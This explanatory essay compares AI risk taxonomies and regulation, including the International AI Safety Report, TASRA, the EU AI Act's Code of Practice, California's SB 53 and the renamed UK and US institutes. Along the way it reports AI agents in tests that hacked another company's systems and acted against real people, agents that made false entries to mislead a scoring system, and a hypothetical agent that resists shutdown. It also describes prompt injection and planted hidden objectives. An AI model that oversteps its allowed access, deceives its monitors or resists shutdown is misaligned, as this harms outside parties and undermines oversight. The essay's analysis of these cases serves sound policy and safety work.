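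The AI agents that broke into another company's computers (example C) are easier to classify. The attack was neither malicious use nor severe enough for the loss-of-control entry. The International AI Safety Report refers readers to its reliability entry for less severe unintended behaviour, so the break-in falls under the same entry as invented court cases, although it required far more capability.

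### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared in January 2025 with the same three categories but 13 entries. The team later removed six and added one.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
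| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | No entry |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global divide in AI research and development | No entry |
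| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | No entry |
| Systemic risks | No entry | Risks to human autonomy |

The 2026 edition dropped the separate entries for bias, privacy and copyright. It describes its focus as "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and says this is meant to complement assessments of broader concerns, such as the work of a UN scientific panel on AI. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics this narrower scope excludes. The footnote does not mention the research divide or market concentration, and a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still lists "concentration of power" among the report's subjects.

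The word "emerging" only partly explains these choices. The 2025 edition listed bias and privacy violations among harms that were already well established, but the same list included scams, sexual images made without consent, and unreliable answers, all of which the 2026 edition still covers. The 2025 edition also described new developments in the areas that later lost their entries, including subtler forms of bias and new privacy risks from AI in healthcare and workplace monitoring. The wish to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work explains the choices better than any difference in how new the risks are.

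The missing subjects still appear in passing. The 2026 edition's examples of reliability problems include biased medical information and an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Copyright comes up in a discussion of why developers disclose so little about their training data.

A leak like the hospital chatbot's (example A) therefore counted as a systemic risk in 2025 and would now count as a malfunction. The new category fits the definitions better, because a single faulty chatbot can reveal a record without any wider change in society. The old privacy entry covered both accidental leaks and deliberate attempts to infer people's secrets. Unlike most of the entries around it, it grouped risks by what the victim loses.

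The biased hiring model (example B) no longer has a clear category. If the employer used a general-purpose model to screen applicants, the case was a malfunction under "bias" in the 2025 edition. It could now count as a reliability problem, but only if that entry, which is mainly about errors, is read broadly. A model built solely for hiring falls outside both editions, which cover only general-purpose AI.

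The February edition appears to be the latest, since the World Internet Conference still cited it in November 2026. On 1 July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, which covers opportunities and impacts as well as risks.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The case for a third category besides misuse and malfunctions is older than the report. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticised the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that it directs attention to the last step before a harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

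Their first example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could make war more likely even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

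AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the second state might fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

Existing pressures can also make AI more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash by braking, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

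Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. From the structural perspective, the risk would often stay much the same. Replacing one general would not remove the pressure to strike first in a nuclear crisis. The Uber case is less clear, because one manager could have insisted on keeping the brake enabled. But another team under the same pressure might have made the same choice as Uber's engineers, so blaming individuals would do little to prevent the next crash.

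The "systemic risks" of the International AI Safety Report cover only half of this idea. They include AI's effects on society, such as job losses, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention. The report does not list the pressures that society puts on AI developers as risks. The 2026 edition discusses competition between safety and speed as a market failure in its chapter on managing risks. The 2024 interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, had a separate heading for "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks. Competition fits that description, since it can lead a company to neglect security, testing and the effects on workers at once.

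Negligence is hard to classify even with three categories. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant suggests that negligent but unintended events would fall between accidents and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" sounds much more as if no specific person or organisation was at fault. A negligent company therefore has a reason to prefer the structural label, even when its managers could have prevented the harm.

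### Critch and Russell's decision tree

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify risks by accountability, based on who caused a harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had also considered intent in an earlier taxonomy, but he assumed that a system's creators all wanted the same thing.

Critch and Russell borrow their method from safety engineers, who start with a failure they want to prevent and divide its possible causes into branches. The tree covers only harm to whole societies. In substance, it asks five questions:

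1. **Is one institution primarily responsible for the technology?** If not, the risk is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. In one story, employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those rejected turn to theft because they cannot find work. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and its predictions come true.
2. **If so, did the creators expect a large effect on society?** If not, the risk is Type 2, "bigger than expected". For example, a company generates hate speech to train a content filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
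3. **If they did, did they foresee the harm?** If not, the risk is Type 3, "worse than expected". An email assistant might learn that users choose its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous, and gradually teach millions of people to distrust one another.
4. **If they foresaw the harm, was it only a side effect of another goal?** This is Type 4, wilful indifference. A company might ignore employees' warnings about a harmful product because it is profitable.
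5. **If they wanted the harm, who were they?** Criminals belong to Type 5 and states to Type 6.

Type 1 also includes a scenario that ends in human extinction. Companies automate their management one by one, because those that do not are too slow to compete. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from humans. People depend on its products and cannot agree when to stop it, even as it uses up farmland, water and oxygen.

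#### Is the tree exhaustive?

Critch and Russell call their taxonomy exhaustive. A tree of yes-or-no questions does put every case in some category, but they accept that this doesn't guarantee the categories are useful. For example, sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but uninformative.

The last question, however, has no yes-or-no answer. Suppose a political party uses AI to frighten a minority away from voting, in a country where this is legal. The party intends the harm, but it is neither a state nor, strictly speaking, a criminal organisation. The tree covers this case only if "criminal" means any attacker other than a state.

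Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a "hedge" in case the other five types leave something out. This makes the tree more complete, but it also makes Type 1 somewhat vague, like an "other" category. Most AI products involve a developer, a company that deploys them and many users, so people could easily disagree about whether one institution is "primarily" responsible.

The same event can also fall under different types in the tree, depending on whose actions the classifier considers. Suppose criminals attach explosives to delivery drones and use them across a country. Critch and Russell treat this as Type 5 because of the criminals' intent. But the drones' manufacturer neither intended nor expected the attack, so answering the tree's questions about the manufacturer leads to Type 2 or Type 3.

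Some answers require evidence about what people knew. The break-in in example C is too small for the tree, but a similar attack could disable a country's hospitals. That attack would be Type 2 if the testers had not expected the agents to affect anyone outside, and Type 4 if they had foreseen the damage and carried on. Investigators might need internal messages to decide which type it was, and would probably not have them in the first days after the attack.

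*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) instead sorts risks by four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Competition and poor safety practices each have a category, so the Uber crash would be easier to classify if the scheme weren't limited to catastrophes. The paper also separates rogue AIs from organisational accidents, whereas the International AI Safety Report treats both loss of control and ordinary failures as malfunctions.

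### Who can act, and where causes combine

Sorting risks by cause is useful mainly because it helps identify who can reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes different measures for each category. AI companies can counter malicious use by blocking attackers' accounts, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Engineers can address malfunctions by training models on difficult inputs and testing them in closed environments. None of these measures would help a translator who loses work because AI translates well. A government could offer retraining, although studies of its effectiveness have had mixed results.

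Sorting by cause is less helpful to victims, because it separates similar harms. If a hospital chatbot reveals a patient's record by mistake, the leak counts as a malfunction, but if a criminal uses an AI system to steal the same record, the theft counts as malicious use. Sorting by kind of harm would put both cases in the same category.

People also have to respond to many incidents before they know the cause, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Even after an investigation, the category can depend on how far back the investigators look. The Uber crash first seemed to result from a technical failure, then from a decision by engineers, and finally from commercial pressure. All three descriptions are partly true, but they suggest different remedies.

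The categories work worst when harm results from both a person's intent and a fault in the system. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Suppose a hospital's agent reads the page, obeys the hidden text and sends patients' files to a criminal. The criminal intended the theft, but it worked only because the agent followed instructions from someone with no authority over it. The International AI Safety Report discusses prompt injection under both cyberattacks and reliability.

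Tampering is even harder to classify. The International AI Safety Report describes how someone might interfere with a model's training to give it a hidden objective, but notes that nobody has established whether such attacks are feasible in practice. To the model's users, the resulting behaviour could look exactly like misalignment, which is a malfunction. An engineer who treated it as a malfunction might retrain the model without looking for the person who had tampered with it, and that person could then tamper with the next version.

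Some harms in the "malicious use" category do not involve malice. The entry on manipulation includes companion chatbots that make users psychologically dependent because developers optimised them to keep people engaged, though the developers may have wanted only a popular product. Critch and Russell's questions would lead to Type 3 if the developers did not foresee the dependence and enough people were affected, and to Type 4 if they knew about it and continued. The difference matters to a regulator because a company that has misunderstood its product may change it after seeing the evidence, while one that already knows may change it only under threat of a fine.

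## Legal categories: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

In law, the category of a risk determines who has to address it, because a regulator can fine a company only for breaking a rule. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, covers both everyday uses of AI and the most capable models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers only catastrophes involving the most capable models.

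### Two systems in one Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is a product that people use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A model is a component of a system, and thousands of products can use the same model.

The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on how much risk a use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, which in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination.

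| Grade | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | "Nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people | Ban | February 2025, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High risk because of the use | Employment, education, biometrics, law enforcement, border control | Risk management and checks for bias | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk because of the product | AI safety components in products under EU safety law | Much the same duties | 2 August 2028 |
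| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Users must know that AI is involved | 2 August 2026, with some later deadlines |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No special duties | – |

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk dates by 16 months for uses and by a year for products. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to a lack of the technical standards that companies need to apply the rules.

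Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the high-risk fields, so the biased hiring model (example B) is high-risk. From December 2027, its developer will have to examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Until then, rejected applicants depend on older discrimination and data protection law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which reduces the conflict between protecting people's privacy and testing whether a model treats them fairly.

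The hospital chatbot (example A) would probably fall under transparency risk, unless it forms part of a regulated medical product. The hospital would have to tell patients they are talking to a machine. That duty would not prevent the leak, which comes under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead.

### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk".

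Article 3 of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its effects must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

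"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in EU law than in the *International AI Safety Report*. The danger of a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen is a systemic risk in EU law, but the report would classify such use as malicious use.

"High-impact capabilities" are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of both kinds of model must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report to the Commission's AI Office.

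The experts who drafted the detailed guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far behind the most advanced. A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models, since a developer who finds a way to train one with less computation may stay below it.

### The four specified risks

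The guidance is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of the Code, specifies four systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks** are risks that a model enables an attack or an accident, for example by making it much easier for a novice to obtain a weapon.
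- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model reliably, for example because of misalignment, deception or self-replication.
- **Cyber offence** covers large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- **Harmful manipulation** is the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

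A company that signs the Code must assess all four risks for every model with systemic risk. For each risk, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer might set one tier at explaining published virology and a higher one at guiding a novice through making a virus. The company must then decide which tiers are acceptable, leave a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is too high.

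Companies must also look for other systemic risks. They start from a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power, and work out which of these their model poses. Companies must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may use other criteria for any other systemic risk that tiers do not suit.

The break-in by AI agents in example C meets the Code's definition of loss of control. It matches the Code's description of cyber offence less well, because that description is mainly about a model helping "malicious actors". A developer that treated cyber offence only as help for malicious actors could measure how well its model hacks without testing whether the model might start an attack unprompted.

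### How discrimination left the main list

Discrimination was on the main list in the first two drafts of the Code.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed risks | Not listed |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the main list | Additional risk that companies must consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
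| Final Code, July 2025 | Example that companies must draw on | Example that companies must draw on |

Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the other five risks in the first draft as cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and manipulation. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation in Brussels, complained that the draft listed discrimination last although there was far more evidence for it than for loss of control, which CDT Europe called "fuzzily conceptualised". It asked the drafters either to put the least speculative risks first or to state that the order meant nothing.

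CDT Europe also objected to the wording "large-scale, illegal discrimination". A model that mistreats a small minority might never affect enough people to count as large-scale, though protecting minorities is the main purpose of discrimination law. The word "illegal" also excludes discrimination based on traits such as social class. The complaint that loss of control lacked evidence is weaker after what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, although that incident was far from a catastrophe.

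The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written by independent experts including Yoshua Bengio, still included discrimination and explained why it could be systemic. If developers build many applications on one model, all of them may inherit the same discriminatory pattern. A thousand employers could then reject the same applicant for the same bad reason, whereas in the past she might have found a fairer employer.

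Three months later the drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reports that politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to protest that "this was never the intention". Brando Benifei, the letter's first signatory, suspected that American pressure played a part but offered no direct evidence. In a separate open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others answered the arguments for the change.

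#### Whether other laws fill the gap

The drafters wrote that risks to rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) reviewed those other laws. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few designated "gatekeepers" and requires no such assessment. How far the GDPR covers a model, as opposed to its training data, depends on the case.

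That leaves the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems. Suppose a software company builds the hiring tool in example B on a large general-purpose model, and the bias comes from that model. The company must manage only the tool's risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. It cannot retrain the model. The model's developer might be able to, but under the third draft it could have chosen not to look for the bias.

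CDT concludes that the Act's risk-management duty would not capture a bias of this kind. This is slightly overstated, because choosing a different model or correcting its rankings is also a design choice. But the software company would be fixing a fault it did not cause and may not be able to detect, since the draft did not require the model's developer to share its methods for detecting bias. Every other company that used the model would have to find the same fault for itself.

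Another argument for the change was that a shorter list would make compliance easy, because many AI companies already had safety frameworks covering the remaining risks. According to the open letter, however, all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights. Companies' existing practices are a reason to expect that they will find a rule convenient, but they are weak evidence about which risks the law covers.

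#### What "specific to" means

The strongest argument for the change is that, by legal definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Small and outdated models discriminate too, so the drafters had some reason to leave discrimination out.

CDT replies with research on African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also become more prejudiced against people who use it. This prejudice qualifies if "specific to" means that a risk grows with a model's capabilities. If the phrase covers only risks posed exclusively by the most advanced models, it excludes the prejudice but may also exclude manipulation, because weaker models can already write persuasive propaganda.

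The Code lists "discriminatory bias" among a model's tendencies, not its capabilities. This supports a possible defense of the drafters, that manipulation is something a model gets better at, while discrimination is a fault. But the Code also lists misalignment, a main cause of loss of control, as a tendency, which weakens that defense.

Recital 110 in the Act's preamble also counts against the drafters' position, since it gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of what systemic risks could include. Recitals do not create duties, but they are good evidence of what the legislators intended.

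As a compromise, the final Code again requires developers to consider discrimination but lets each one decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of it. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that decided it need not test its model for discrimination could therefore still have to report discrimination by that model.

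### Thirteen categories in the academic literature

Researchers who used the Act's definition as their starting point arrived at a much longer list. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452, which three researchers screened independently. They checked 112 of these closely and kept 86, from which they drew 50 sources of risk and 13 categories:

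- control, security, warfare
- democracy, information, power, governance
- discrimination, fundamental rights
- economy, environment, harms to non-humans, irreversible change

The grouping here is only for convenience, since Uuk and colleagues list the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking them.

Five of the 13 correspond roughly to the Code's four specified risks. "Control" matches loss of control, "warfare" includes CBRN weapons, "security" includes cyberattacks, and "information" and "democracy" both overlap with manipulation. Most of the other eight appear only in the Code's longer list of examples. The Code treats irreversible change as a feature that makes any risk more serious, rather than as a risk in itself. This seems the better choice, because extinction and the loss of a democracy are both irreversible but have little else in common.

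The taxonomy has other overlaps. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so example B, repeated across a whole economy, would fit two categories. The "Governance" category describes regulators' failure to keep up, which is more a cause of harm than a type of harm.

The comparison cannot show that the Code's list is too short. Uuk and colleagues aimed to record what academics describe as large-scale risks, without judging how plausible each one is. They searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and "existential risk" in connection with AI in general, so their documents did not have to concern capabilities specific to the most advanced models. That condition greatly shortened the Code's list but had little effect on theirs. Their 2024 version is also based on a quick reading of the 86 documents, with fuller coding to follow.

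### Catastrophic risk in California

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a single risk category. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of three things:

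1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires both a threshold of harm and one of three kinds of conduct, though Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents all four as alternatives. If a model helped someone make a poison that injured ten people, the case would involve the first kind of conduct but would not meet the harm threshold.

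SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes dangers from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activities of the federal government. Under the second exclusion, a federal agency's lawful use of a model would not count as a catastrophic risk even if it killed hundreds of people.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not define an acceptable level of risk, so each company sets its own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier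 Safety Frameworks* notes that breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation.

Neither example A nor example B comes close to meeting the definition. A hiring model could reject a million qualified applicants because of their ethnicity without causing any injury or property damage in the law's sense. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition also excludes slow harms, however large they become, including most of what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

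#### Loss of control as a legal term

Under SB 53, evading human control is one route to a catastrophic risk. The law also lists "loss of control" separately, among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The law does not define the term, and a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury to at least one person.

If a hospital's AI agent keeps running after staff try to shut it down, that is a loss of control under the EU's Code, even if it does no damage. In California, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control only if a patient was harmed. The developer would have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if it found that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

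California's test is easier to apply because investigators usually find it easier to establish that someone was hurt than that a model was beyond anyone's control. But under it, regulators may not hear of near misses, the early signs that Stix and colleagues wanted officials to recognise.

Another kind of critical safety incident partly fills this gap. Developers must report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. They do not have to report deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it.

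In Example C, the agents injured no one and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in by itself is not an incident. But some of the agents at Hugging Face made false entries to mislead the scoring system, and those might count as one. OpenAI had not designed the exercise to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. Lawyers could still argue about whether a scoring system counts as "monitoring", and whether small false entries show a higher risk of catastrophe. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would be weaker on this point because it exempts structured testing.

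### What company frameworks cover

Both laws rely on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, so a risk category in the law has little effect if companies address it poorly in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

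The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were to be expected. The scores also measure commitments on paper, not what companies do in practice. It may be fairer to compare the companies with the best practices among them. A company that copied the strongest practices found among the 12 would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

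The frameworks focus on categories fixed in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks not yet identified, although developers following the EU's Code must search beyond its four specified risks. The open letter of 2025 found that Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. This omission fits the frameworks' purpose of managing catastrophic risks, but it means that regulators cannot expect to learn about discrimination from them.

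Legal categories may make the documents more alike. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code's third draft, covers the same four main risks as the final Code. A company that starts from such a sample will probably cover loss of control but may give little thought to other risks outside those four.

A developer's framework can also cover a risk category without offering a remedy for it. The SaferAI researchers found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". For CBRN risks, a developer can filter a model's answers or restrict who may use it, but for loss of control, most of the frameworks describe open research questions instead of measures.

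## From safety to security: the renamed British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025, when the two governments dropped the word "safety" from the names and announced remits centred on national security.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks that the institute will study: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

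Every danger on that list involves a person who means harm. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added the danger of losing control of advanced AI, which involves no such person and which he said would be catastrophic. He said that the institute's scientists also want to understand how AI "could undermine human control". The press release does not mention this part of the work.

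Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. His example was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. The biased hiring model (example B) is therefore still the department's concern. But if the bias comes from a large general-purpose model, the government team that works most closely with the model's developer is probably not looking for it.

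People disagree about whether the institute's remit changed. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, says the new name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on". He told ITN that he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the institute's November 2023 mandate. Both accounts could be true if the institute had a broad mandate but worked on a narrower set of risks. Even then, the announcement made that narrower focus public policy. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

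### America's two new names

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In late May 2025, its planned new name still included "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

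The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre must also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Some of its other tasks, such as guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, concern trade more than risk.

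Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) calls this language somewhat contradictory.

| Subject | British institute, February 2025 | American centre, June 2025 |
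|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included in Kyle's speech | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Outside the focus | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI models | Tests of models from any country | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence |

In autumn 2026 the American body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the center now studies AI far beyond human ability. The opening description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 wording,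 except that "SI" replaces "AI".

### Safety and security as technical terms

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes a stricter use of the two terms, based on whether an adversary is involved. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" and AI security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A security problem requires something of value, an adversary who wants to steal or damage it, and a weakness the adversary can exploit.

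Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that might change on its way to the recipient. Suppose a hospital sends a dose of 250 and adds the sum of the digits, 7, as a check. (Real checksums use better formulas.) If noise on the line turns 250 into 290, the digits add up to 11, and the recipient knows something is wrong. But a saboteur can change the dose to 950 and the sum to 14, and the message will pass the check. To detect tampering, the hospital needs a code calculated with a secret key. Engineers therefore need to know whether they are guarding against accidents or attackers.

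The hiring model is a safety problem by this criterion, and Lin and colleagues explicitly list bias under safety. The hospital chatbot (example A) is also a safety problem, because nobody attacked it. But Lin and colleagues' table of examples lists "protecting patient data privacy" under security, which fits the theft of records better than a chatbot revealing one by mistake.

The agents that broke into another company's computers (example C) are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues' adversaries are all people: hackers, criminals, state-backed groups and malicious insiders. The break-in was therefore a safety failure for the company running the test. The company that was broken into needed the same defences as it would against a human hacker, so for its staff the break-in was a security problem. To give the case a single label, someone would have to decide whether an AI agent can be an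 adversary.

### How the institutes use "security"

Lin and colleagues define security as protecting the AI system, whereas the institutes are mainly concerned with protecting people from attackers who use AI as a tool. Someone who asks a model how to make a nerve agent is attacking the model only if they first have to defeat its safeguards. Lin and colleagues blur this distinction by also treating deliberate misuse as a security matter. Their formal definition better fits two parts of the institutes' work, the British tests of whether attackers can get around a model's safeguards and the American search for backdoors.

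Britain departs further from the definition by including loss of control, which can happen without an adversary. Kyle acknowledged this in his speech, citing the first *International AI Safety Report* on risks that come from AI models themselves. The lack of an attacker therefore doesn't explain why the institute left out bias, since it kept loss of control. Severity explains the British choices better, since the press release promises work on "the most serious risks". "Security" here refers to what is under threat, much as *anquan* does in the Chinese schemes.

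Focusing on attackers can also hide side effects. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. An evaluator who measured only the model's resistance to attacks would record an improvement and miss these side effects.

### What the institutes have published since

The British institute has published work on both loss of control and social harms. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken "sustained action against real people". The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it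 designs tests. By October it could resume most of its testing. Nobody had attacked the institute, so in Lin and colleagues' terms this was a safety failure.

The AI Security Institute's research on social harms includes large experiments, published in the journal *Science*, on how chatbots persuade people. A foreign government could use such persuasion for propaganda, which would make it a security matter even in the narrow sense. But the findings are also relevant when a company's chatbot misleads users without anyone intending it. The institute's work is therefore broader than its name suggests, and its stated goal is still to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

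The American centre's recent work is closer to its 2025 remit. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure can produce a useful substance or a harmful one. Models generally answered about half of them correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

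Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is useful evidence about safeguards, though it does not measure how many people could turn a correct answer into a weapon.

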